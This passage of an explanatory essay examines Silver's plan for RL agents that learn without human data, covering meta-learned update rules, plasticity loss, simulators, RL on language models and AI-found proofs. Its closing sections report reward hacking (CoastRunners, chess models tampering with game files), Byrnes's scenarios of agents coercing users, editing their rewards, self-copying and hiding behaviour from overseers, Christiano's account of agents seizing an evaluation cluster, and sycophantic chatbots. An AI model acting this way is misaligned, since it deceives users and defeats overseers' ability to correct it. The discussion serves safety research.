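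*GREMLIN* (2026) reports that finding Disco57 took about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion in total, equivalent to only three ordinary training runs of 200 million steps on each game. *GREMLIN* followed the same procedure with much smaller agents in randomly generated environments and used 224.8 million steps in total, about 150 times fewer. Its agents ran for 100,000 to 1 million steps before new ones replaced them, compared with 20 to 200 million for DiscoRL's. *GREMLIN* chose the shorter lifetimes mainly to save money and did not establish that they were long enough.

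Even DiscoRL automated only part of an RL researcher's job. Silver told TalkRL in 2024 that the work concerned the update rule, while people still chose the type of network and the optimiser. People also designed the measure that the outer loop used to judge rules, and improving that measure improved the results. The team designed the rule network so that it could express the kinds of algorithms people had already invented. These choices include a lot of human knowledge about learning, though they don't count as human data in the usual sense.

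DiscoRL also cannot help agents with a task like the one with 12 unrewarded steps. The outer loop compares rules by the reward that agents earn, so if no agent earns any, it has no basis for choosing one rule over another. Disco57 may help agents learn more from each reward, but a superlearner would still need a way to find rewards in the first place.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

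A superlearner is supposed to keep learning indefinitely, but two separate problems make this hard for neural networks. The better known one is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. It can happen even when a network is capable of holding both the old skills and the new ones. Suppose a tiny network multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it has learned to answer 2 for the inputs (1, 1). It then trains on a new example, the inputs (1, 0), for which the answer should be 3. Training raises the first weight to 3 but doesn't change the second, because its input is zero. The network now gets the new example right but answers 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both correct answers, and the network could have found them by alternating between the two examples in training.

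Simulation makes this remedy easy to use. The company can return its agents to old crucibles to rehearse old skills while they learn new ones. An agent in the real world can store some of its experience, but it cannot return to past conditions. A complete solution to forgetting may therefore be less urgent for Silver's plan than for one based on a single stream of real experience.

Rehearsal does not solve the other problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues studied it in a 2024 paper in Nature. They had a network learn to distinguish two kinds of image, then two other kinds, and so on for thousands of pairs. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs could not lower its score. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same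 as that of a much simpler linear model.

RL agents showed the same decline. The team trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to walk while the friction of the ground changed every 2 million steps. A standard RL method coped with the first surface but then did progressively worse. Even when the friction stayed constant, the agent improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, presumably because its changing behaviour kept changing the data it learned from. A superlearner would go through many more changes than this ant.

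One cause is that parts of the network stop working. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training makes that input negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero, and the usual training method can no longer correct it. As more units stop working or duplicate each other, the network has fewer useful units for learning new skills.

Dohare's team addressed this with continual backpropagation. The method trains the network as usual but tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer. It regularly replaces a few of the least useful units with new ones with random incoming weights. With 1,000 eligible units and a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, it replaces one unit every ten steps. Each new unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it does not affect the network's output at first. The method also protects new units from replacement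 for a while. With this change, the image classifier kept learning well over thousands of tasks. The ant also did much better, particularly when the team combined the method with a penalty on large weights.

These networks were tiny compared with a modern LLM, and the experiments addressed plasticity rather than forgetting. In August 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" too. His proposed cure combines new random units with a separate step size for every weight, which the system learns, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. In the small example above, that could protect an important weight, though the system would have to work out which weights those are. Sutton expects the combination to produce much better continual learning within a couple of years. He and Javed still have to demonstrate it on a large network.

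Javed does not think developers could apply these algorithms to an existing LLM, because the model has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. They would have to train a new model from scratch, which Ineffable Intelligence already intends to do.

Companies that build on LLMs are also working on continual learning. Javed mentioned the programming tool Cursor, which collects data from many users and updates its autocomplete model in one batch. He considers this an inefficient form of continual learning, because a user who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else. Ronak Malde, whose company Trajectory sells a similar service to other businesses, called such batch updates "pseudo continual learning" in another Sequoia episode.

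### Sutton's case against simulators

Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in Toronto in 2026, after both had worked at John Carmack's Keen Technologies, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The lab is named after Sutton's proposed architecture, Options and Knowledge. According to The Decoder, the agent would start without knowledge of any particular world, learn only by interacting with its environment, and pursue a single numerical reward. Silver could agree with all of that, but the dispute is about which environment the agent should learn in.

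Sutton and Javed base their position on the big world hypothesis. In a talk summarised by Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), Javed presented it as the claim that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. An agent that cannot represent everything has to concentrate on its present surroundings and change its approximations when it moves on, so it has to keep learning even if the world's laws never change.

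A bigger computer would not remove the limitation, because the world also contains other agents. Javed argues that two of the world's largest AI systems could not fully model each other, since each is as complex as the other. *The World Is Bigger! a Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* formalises this idea with an agent that is part of its environment and therefore limited by it, whatever the agent's capacity. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) had also criticised the field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation.

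Sutton concludes from this hypothesis that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the world. He gave the example of a robot whose motors wear out in ways no programmer has foreseen. He also said that nobody can simulate what is going on in another person's mind, which matters to any agent that deals with people. Javed mentioned a drone that navigates by echoes, as a bat does. People would have to understand this kind of navigation before they could simulate it well, but a drone that learns from its own flights would not have to wait for that understanding.

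Sonya Huang objected that several self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and then adapt their systems to real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers built those simulators and presumably corrected them repeatedly after comparing them with reality. He asked why the agent shouldn't do this itself. He and Sutton want agents to learn their own world models from experience, plan with them, and correct them when a prediction fails. They don't object to simulation itself.

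MuZero learns a model and plans with it, which Sutton overlooked when he said that no one in the field had yet done both. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers itself. MuZero's model predicts one move at a time, while a person planning a trip thinks about flights and cities. The narrower claim is more defensible, and a superlearner would also need to discover such abstractions.

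Silver has a good reply on several points. An agent that knows nothing makes a huge number of mistakes, and in a simulator it can make them quickly and without hurting anyone. XLand's 800 years of play would be impossible for a single robot. A simulator also doesn't have to copy reality exactly to prepare an agent for it. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation, varying the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties. Over the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice, the system learned to adjust to whatever hand it was controlling. It then worked on a real hand, though it completed the hardest scrambles only about 20 percent of the time. Engineers had still modelled that particular hand and cube, as Javed would point out.

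The big world hypothesis also gives Silver an argument for simulation. If other agents make the world too complex to master, then a crucible full of learning agents is also too complex for any one of them to master, and it would keep producing new situations as they improved. This answers the objection that simulated worlds are small, but they could still be inaccurate. However much the agents learned about each other, they would learn nothing about the people Sutton wants them to understand.

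A superlearner could work on proofs or algorithms in simulation indefinitely without its simulator being wrong. For robotics, medicine or economics, Silver's plan needs a second stage in the real world, where the agent would have to continue learning.

Sutton and Javed are less strict than Silver about human data. Javed said that developers can do as much pre-training as they want, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. Sutton accepts prior knowledge in principle and expects future robots to start as copies of experienced ones instead of learning everything again. The objection to any human starting point is therefore largely Silver's. Sutton objects to a fixed simulator, and a developer could accept one objection without the other.

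An experiment could help settle the disagreement about simulators by comparing how much real experience an agent still needs after leaving its simulator with how much an agent needs if it learns in the real world from the start. XLand gives a rough idea of the scale. Its 100 million steps of additional training on one new task took half an hour of computing, but a single robot acting at the agent's rate in simulated time would need about five months. AdA adapted within minutes, which would be fast enough for a robot, but its new tasks all came from the simulator it had trained in.

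## 2025 and 2026: reinforcement learning on top of language models

LLM developers get around the exploration problem by starting RL from a pre-trained model, which already solves some problems some of the time. This is simpler than building a curriculum for a system that learns from scratch. Silver expects the approach to reach a limit because such a model builds on human knowledge. Researchers have measured what RL adds to a pre-trained model, and in 2026 the largest labs tried their models on unsolved math problems.

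### Sixteen answers to one question

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an early and detailed account of RL with verifiable rewards. The Chinese company trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning and the final answer between the right markers. The company then calculated an "advantage" for each answer:

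advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token of the correct answers more probable and every token of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. The group's average replaces a value estimate, so the company doesn't have to train a second large network.

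Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. One caps the effect of any token whose probability has already shifted a lot. The other is a penalty for differing from a reference model, like the penalty that kept AlphaStar close to human play. But DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the model could gradually move far from its starting point.

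On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. It reached 86.7 percent when it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer. The model generated about 5.3 million answers in training, close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first run. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to stop, recheck its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for this.

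The "Zero" in R1-Zero's name rules out much less human data than it does in AlphaGo Zero's. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a large amount of mathematics and code. DeepSeek-AI credits this text with enabling the model to write plausible solutions for RL to select from. The company skipped only the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit exploration. Silver makes the same argument about a much larger amount of human data.

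The evidence for that suspicion is weak. Another version, trained to imitate a few thousand readable solutions before RL, scored 74.0 percent on the AIME. That is a little below R1-Zero, but its RL stage also differed from R1-Zero's. After further training on both examples and rewards, the finished R1 model scored 79.8 percent.

One of those differences bears on Silver's claim that human language is a ceiling for reasoning. R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese within a single solution. To make R1's reasoning more readable, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for staying in one language during training, and found that this slightly lowered performance. That drop is at most weak support for Silver's claim, because it was small and a mixture of English and Chinese is still human language.

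### One try or 256 tries

R1-Zero's higher score could reflect new abilities or more reliable use of old ones. To distinguish between these, researchers let a model try each problem many times and report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. A model with a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try will usually fail on a single try, but its chance of at least one success in 64 tries is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 percent.

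A model can therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other. Suppose model A has a 10 percent chance of solving each problem in a test, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. With one try per problem, A solves 10 percent on average and B solves 50 percent. With 64 tries per problem, A solves 99.9 percent on average and B still solves 50 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models with RL training won when they had one try, but the base models (the same models before RL) caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. In one experiment, the gap widened as training went on. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on competition problems it had not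 trained on:

| RL training steps | Solved in one try | Solved in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The team also found that, on the 2024 AIME, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained counterpart solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. Of the six problems they could judge clearly, five had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests.

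Yue and colleagues attribute the result to the pre-trained model that RL starts from. RL needs pre-training because it would otherwise almost never find a reward in text. But when a pre-trained model tries anything unfamiliar, it mostly produces nonsense, which goes unrewarded, so RL reinforces what the model already tends to write. They recommend better exploration and more interaction with an environment, citing Silver and Sutton's essay. They share much of Silver's diagnosis, but their account also implies that a superlearner would have great trouble with language.

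### Does RL add abilities?

The experiment in the table used about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the outcome. A 2025 paper on a method called ProRL argued that prolonged RL does change it, letting a model solve problems its base model cannot.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that RL can create a new ability by improving its component skills. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30 percent of the time. It will complete all ten about once in 170,000 tries, so 256 tries will almost certainly fail. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90 percent, the model will complete the whole solution 35 percent of the time. Sharpening the individual steps has let the model solve a problem that was practically out of reach, so for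 long tasks the distinction between "sharpening" and "adding abilities" partly disappears.

RL on the hard problem would not have helped this model. When every answer in a group fails, all the advantages are zero. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, all the answers in a group of 16 will fail 98 percent of the time. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with worked solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they looked for problems at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 tries and had it imitate solutions to 20 of them. Then they continued with RL. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved in 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5.

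Cai and colleagues found that very few examples were enough for a model to start solving new problems. But the new solution methods came from the teacher, and RL then made them reliable. Cai and colleagues did not show that RL could find such methods by itself.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), many researchers now think the effect of RL depends on how close a task is to what the base model can already do. RL makes the model more reliable at tasks it sometimes solves, and may produce new behaviour at the edge of its competence. This would explain why experiments have supported different sides.

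In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a small base model with its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the researchers inserted the RL model's choice. They did this at only about 4 percent of positions, yet it recovered 90.5 percent of RL's improvement in single-attempt accuracy. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the RL model always did, recovered 35 percent.

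The later insertions were harder to imitate. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, its score fell from 10 percent to 4.5 percent. RL had apparently trained the model to check its work when doing so was useful, which is a skill in itself even if the base model could already check its work.

With 256 tries, the RL model's lead disappeared, and both models solved about 61 percent of the problems. The combination of the two solved 67.5 percent. RL had made useful changes to individual decisions but had also made the solutions more alike, and the combination kept more of their variety. If this holds for larger models, the narrowing that Yue's team found is partly a side effect that better methods could avoid.

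All these studies measure RL against what a base model can do in a few hundred tries. Silver's claim is about a different limit, the extent of human knowledge. If a base model writes a proof unknown to mathematicians once in 256 tries, it has already passed that limit, and RL that raises its success rate to one in two would make the ability useful.

### Proofs that people had not found

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. An Ars Technica article, reposted by SoylentNews, noted that the model had combined existing ideas without introducing a new technique. The result refuted the claim that LLMs cannot go beyond what people know, but not the weaker claim that they can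 only recombine human ideas.

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October, is also evidence against the weaker claim. A unique game is a puzzle in which a player colours the points of a network, and each link has a rule under which the colour of one end determines the colour of the other. If all the rules are compatible, the puzzle is easy, because choosing one point's colour settles the colour of every point connected to it. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks where a player can satisfy almost all of the rules from networks where a player can satisfy almost none. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. The conjecture implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions to many optimisation problems is also NP-hard.

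The proof comes with a version that the Lean proof checker accepts. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked towards proving the conjecture for many years. She found the paper terribly written, but wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets a test detect errors by reading only a few symbols. The new code differs from both the long code and the short code, which earlier work had relied on.

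Moshkovitz was reacting on the night of the release, before anyone had fully understood the proof, and later study may find more closely related codes. People were also making progress. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Still, an expert who knew the human approaches well did not recognise this one. Go commentators responded to move 37 in roughly the same way.

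Later in October, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Researchers had found faster algorithms, but under the hypothesis there was some fixed number c above 1 such that no algorithm's running time could grow more slowly than cⁿ. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than cⁿ for every c above 1. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input.

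This result bears more directly than the others on Silver's flat-Earth argument. Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and many papers built on it. An LLM that could only repeat the prevailing belief would not have refuted it. Aaronson gives a second example from OpenAI's October release, a result that settled a question about quantum computing he had helped pose in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

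The comparison with a flat Earth has limits. Researchers knew the hypothesis was unproved, so their writing gave a model reasons to doubt it. Refuting it also required no measurements.

### What these systems owe to human mathematics

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. According to Not Boring's *Weekly Dose of Optimism #221*, they worked on it for six weeks and produced 17 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the proof appears to draw on the full power of modern work in the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. A superlearner that began with nothing would have to rediscover a large part of that work or find another route. This is a strong reason for a developer who wants new theorems soon to start from human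 text.

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows a more limited use of AI. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B. Its rank is the number of independent families of solutions in which x and y are fractions. Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie* explains that mathematicians took 18 years to raise the highest known rank from at least 28 to at least 29. Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell then used Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within days. They asked Claude for a curve with 30 independent points on it, which a program can check.

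Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reported that AI-assisted searches had since reached rank 32, using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The searches broke records quickly but did not settle the underlying question of whether ranks can grow without limit. Together with the Unique Games proof, this suggests that LLMs' originality varies greatly from problem to problem.

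Outsiders cannot say how much RL contributed to any of these results. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, OpenAI gave a single internal model about 4,000 problems and used an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution found. Most of the problems came with the same prompt, which told the model to solve each one even if it was "open". These details describe how OpenAI used the model, but not what share of its training was RL, on which tasks or with what rewards. The Unique Games paper refers constantly to earlier work, however, so the model had clearly learned from human mathematics.

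### How Silver could reply

Mathematics is a special case because software can check a proof, so success there does not imply success in medicine or economics. But a superlearner in a simulator would also need automatic rewards, so this limitation gives Silver's approach no advantage over RL on an LLM.

Silver wants a system that invents whole fields, so he could also answer that proving new theorems is not enough. People had already posed all these problems and defined their terms, and many were famous because people thought they mattered. Tao's verdict on the Riemann proof supports this reply: "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" (quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). The proof is too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians value a proof largely for the ideas they can reuse.

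At least one result of 2026 is an exception to Tao's verdict. Root.cz reports that by the end of October, researchers in Bochum had built on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to design a faster method for solving the problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on for its security. The amount of computation it would need in practice is unknown.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, gives Silver's reply more support. The company announced a proof that the theory has a sound mathematical basis, with 1,147 pages of argument and a Lean version. In the blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes that the proof solves half of the Yang–Mills Millennium Prize problem, and sees "little in the way of the new ideas" that physics needs. OpenAI also described part of the material as a completion of the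 Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, but Woit objects that it lacks the Higgs field that the Standard Model requires. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe the world.

An LLM-based system would answer Silver's argument better if it proposed a new physical theory that experiments confirmed. A superlearner would have to pass the same test, and it would start without physicists' published measurements.

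### Models trained only on old text

Developers can test a version of the flat-Earth argument by training an LLM only on text from before a certain year. In late 2025, Daniel Göttlich, Hans-Joachim Voth and colleagues described Ranke-4B, a family of such models for historical research. The earliest model's training text ends in 1913. Each has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens of dated text.

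A model with that cutoff could be used for an experiment in physics. By 1913, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein explained the difference with general relativity in 1915. The model would learn Newton's theory from pre-training on old text. Researchers could then give it data on planetary orbits and use RL to reward equations that predict them more accurately than Newton's. If the model found something like Einstein's equations, this would be strong evidence that an LLM can move beyond the beliefs in its training text.

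A failure would be harder to interpret, because a small historical model might simply lack the general ability needed. DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from about 185 times as much text as the Ranke models. A success would also need careful checks, because a wrongly dated book or a later editor's footnote could reveal the answer. The researchers, who know the answer, could also steer the model towards it through their choice of data and rewards.

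Pre-training a model on old text without RL would confirm only that imitation preserves mistakes. This is the least controversial part of Silver's argument, and it is one reason LLM developers add RL.

### Human text as a cheap start

Their main reasons for keeping human text are that it already exists and that a model trained on it earns rewards from the start of RL. R1-Zero initially scored 15.6 percent on AIME. If its chance of answering each training question correctly had been the same, 93 percent of its first groups of 16 answers would have contained at least one correct answer.

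On this view, human knowledge matters less as training continues, because the rewards do not depend on whether a solution looks human. The October proofs suggest that a model can get well beyond its starting point, at least in mathematics. Yue's results suggest that RL can also narrow what a model tries. This would do the most harm where all human text shares the same mistaken approach. Silver's argument for starting from scratch is strongest in those cases, but nobody can list them in advance.

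A direct comparison would train one agent from scratch and another from a pre-trained model on the same task. AlphaStar's test did this for StarCraft, and the agent without human data lost badly. Ordinary mathematics questions would reveal little, because the agent trained from scratch would have to discover written language before it could earn any reward. A fairer task would have few possible actions, some reward for beginners, and existing human writing about it, such as writing very short programs in a language with a dozen instructions.

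The comparison should include the computing used for pre-training and continue until both agents stop improving. LLM developers would expect the pre-trained agent to lead early. Silver's theory predicts that the agent without pre-training would eventually overtake it, as AlphaGo Zero overtook the network that imitated human players. Ineffable Intelligence could run this test in one of its crucibles.

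## Rewards and the safety of a system that learns without human examples

Such a test would show which agent earns more reward, but not whether people would approve of its methods. Ineffable Intelligence has disclosed little about its rewards, though it has hinted that they will be simple. Even if almost any reward could make an agent intelligent, as *Reward is enough* proposed, the choice of reward would still matter for safety. The paper's pebble collector might build a company to get more pebbles, but it might also steal them, because its reward does not penalize theft.

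### How training selects an exploit

A reward is a measurement, and it can differ from what the designer wants. Suppose a cleaning robot earns more reward the less dirt a camera sees. It discovers two strategies:

| Strategy | True worth | Measured reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: clean the floor, leaving a few stains | 8 | 8 |
| Exploit: sweep all the dirt under the furniture | 2 | 10 |

Training uses only the measured reward, so it makes the exploit more likely. If the robot chooses the exploit with probability p, its measured reward averages 8 + 2p and the true worth of its work averages 8 − 6p. As p goes from 0 to 1, the average reward rises from 8 to 10 while the average true worth falls from 8 to 2. Researchers call this reward hacking. A designer who watches only the reward will think the robot is improving.

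The designer could deduct 5 points whenever an inspector finds hidden dirt. If the inspector finds it 60 percent of the time, the exploit earns 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 7 points on average, so honest cleaning is again the better strategy. But the robot may then discover a hiding place where the inspector finds the dirt only 20 percent of the time. The exploit now earns 9 points on average, so training selects it again.

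An agent has to try an exploit before training can reinforce it. A superlearner would need to explore very well to find rewards at all, and this would also help it find exploits.

In a well-known case it described in 2016, OpenAI trained an RL agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average about 20 percent higher than human players.

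LLMs with RL training have done similar things. The Cognitive Revolution's *Reward Hacking by Reasoning Models & Loss of Control Scenarios* discusses a 2025 study by Palisade Research in which such models played chess against a strong program. Some cheated by tampering with the game software, for example by editing the file that stored the position. Palisade tested finished models, so the study does not show which part of their training led to the cheating.

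AlphaZero could not have cheated in this way because its only possible actions were legal moves. The models in Palisade's study could also run commands on the computer. Silver and Sutton want agents with a much wider range of actions than AlphaZero had, which would give those agents more ways to tamper with their rewards.

### A reward that users can adjust

In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton accept that an agent pursuing one fixed signal would not do whatever its users want. They suggest that a neural network could instead calculate the reward, as a single number, from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user's goal was to get fitter, that number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use these reports to adjust the network.

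Suppose the network scores steps and sleep from 0 to 1 and gives steps a weight of 0.7 and sleep 0.3. In one week, the agent gets the user to walk a lot but sleep badly, for scores of 1 and 0.5. The reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. In another week, the scores are 0.6 and 1, and the reward is 0.72. The agent would learn to repeat the first week. If the user reports feeling worse after that week, the system might swap the weights. The first week would then earn 0.65 and the second 0.88, so the agent would learn to repeat the second week, when the user slept well.

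Silver argued in a Google DeepMind podcast that such a system might be safer than one with a fixed goal. He used the thought experiment of an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and covers the world with them. An AI that took account of human distress, he said, would change course once the paperclips began to upset people. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

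People often realise only afterwards that they asked for the wrong thing, and the proposal lets them correct it. But the correction relies on feedback from users, and an agent that learns in a simulation without people has no users. Ineffable Intelligence would have to add this feedback later or find another way to adjust the reward.

### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will probably depend much more on RL than LLMs do. But in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (April 2025), he argues that their proposal would produce an agent indifferent to whether people live or die.

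He starts with the reward signals. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker or force its user to exercise. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner. It might also gather money and computing power around the world, because these could help with almost any goal.

Byrnes argues that user feedback does not solve this problem because feedback is also a measurement. If a user's satisfaction raises the reward, the agent can gain by pressuring the user into giving good ratings. Adjusting the weights of the reward signals doesn't help either if every possible combination would lead a very capable agent to do something terrible. Byrnes compares a hypothetical system that chooses weights for 100 different signals to a "100-dimensional snake pit".

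Even a perfect reward might not be enough, because an agent that plans ahead judges its plans by their estimated value. Training makes these estimates accurate for familiar situations, but they can be badly wrong for a new kind of plan. Normally, the agent tries the plan, gets a low reward and corrects its estimate. But if the plan is to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward, the correction may come too late. Researchers call this problem goal misgeneralisation. Byrnes gives the human example of people who avoid an addictive drug because they value a life without addiction more than the pleasure of taking it, even though their brain's reward system would favour the drug.

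Developers usually deal with unwanted behaviour by changing the reward or the environment and retraining the agent. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems. It would fail once an agent could foresee that people will switch it off or retrain it if they see certain behaviour, because the agent would then have a reason to hide that behaviour until nobody could stop it. On this view, years of success with weaker agents would be weak evidence that the method will work on a much stronger one.

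Byrnes also doubts that an agent would become kind by observing people. An agent that watches a man queue for ice cream can learn what he wants and how to get ice cream itself, but this gives it no reason to care whether he gets any. Most people have innate social drives that make them care about others, and LLMs learn to behave like people by imitating what people write. A superlearner would have neither influence, unless its designers found a reward that made it value kindness for its own sake. Byrnes is working on how the human brain does this and says nobody has the answer yet.

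His examples show that an agent could exploit every signal in the proposal. His prediction that it would coerce or kill people is less certain, because it assumes that training will produce an agent that pursues its goals without restraint, and that the agent will have enough power to act on them. No experiment has tested this with an agent as capable as the one he has in mind.

Designers could limit the risk by rewarding only short-term results. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little reason to spend months gaining power. But it would also be unable to pursue long projects, which Silver and Sutton regard as one of the main benefits of their approach. A discount factor close enough to 1 for scientific research would also make long-term schemes against people worthwhile.

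Sutton replied to Byrnes on X. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton questioned why people already feel threatened by AIs that "don't even exist yet". Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton themselves predict in their essay how future agents will behave by reasoning about the agents' algorithms, so others can reason about the dangers in the same way.

One reader of the critique suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway to make AI extremely capable, in which case they could use the same methods to make it safe. Byrnes replied that AI companies would probably soon use ordinary retraining to stop LLMs from lying and cheating, but that this would not solve the problem for future RL agents. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, he again warned of ruthless AI.

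### Models that want high scores

Byrnes seems to have been too optimistic about LLMs. In November 2026, Paul Christiano argued in the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI risk, that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano helped invent RL from human feedback and is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. He said that penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. He thinks developers cannot yet rely on any of the proposed fixes.

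Christiano cited an incident in which AI agents OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. He thinks this "Hugging Face hack" followed almost the same course as an AI attempt to seize power, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to take over completely. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 percent if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He calls any such estimate subjective because there is no quantitative model or set of comparable events to base it on.

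The models in these cases were trained on human text before they were trained with rewards. That text included material about tests, lies and computer break-ins, so their behaviour does not show how a system without that knowledge would act. But if Christiano is right that training for high scores causes the problem, leaving out human text would not remove the cause, because a superlearner would learn from reward alone.

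The computer scientist Stuart Russell sees a milder form of the same problem in chatbots. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, he says that RL has trained them to please their users, so they give the answers people expect even when those answers are false. He proposes AI that is never completely certain of its objective. For example, a robot might be 90 percent sure that its owner wants it to cut down a tree. It would lose 100 points for a mistake and 1 point for asking first. Cutting the tree down without asking has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 points, so the robot asks. If it were 99.9 percent sure, the expected loss would be only 0.1 points, and it would go ahead.

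Russell's approach therefore works only if the robot's confidence is justified. It would also require a superlearner to get evidence about what people want, which can come only from people. So human data may be necessary for setting goals, even if a superlearner can acquire skills without it.

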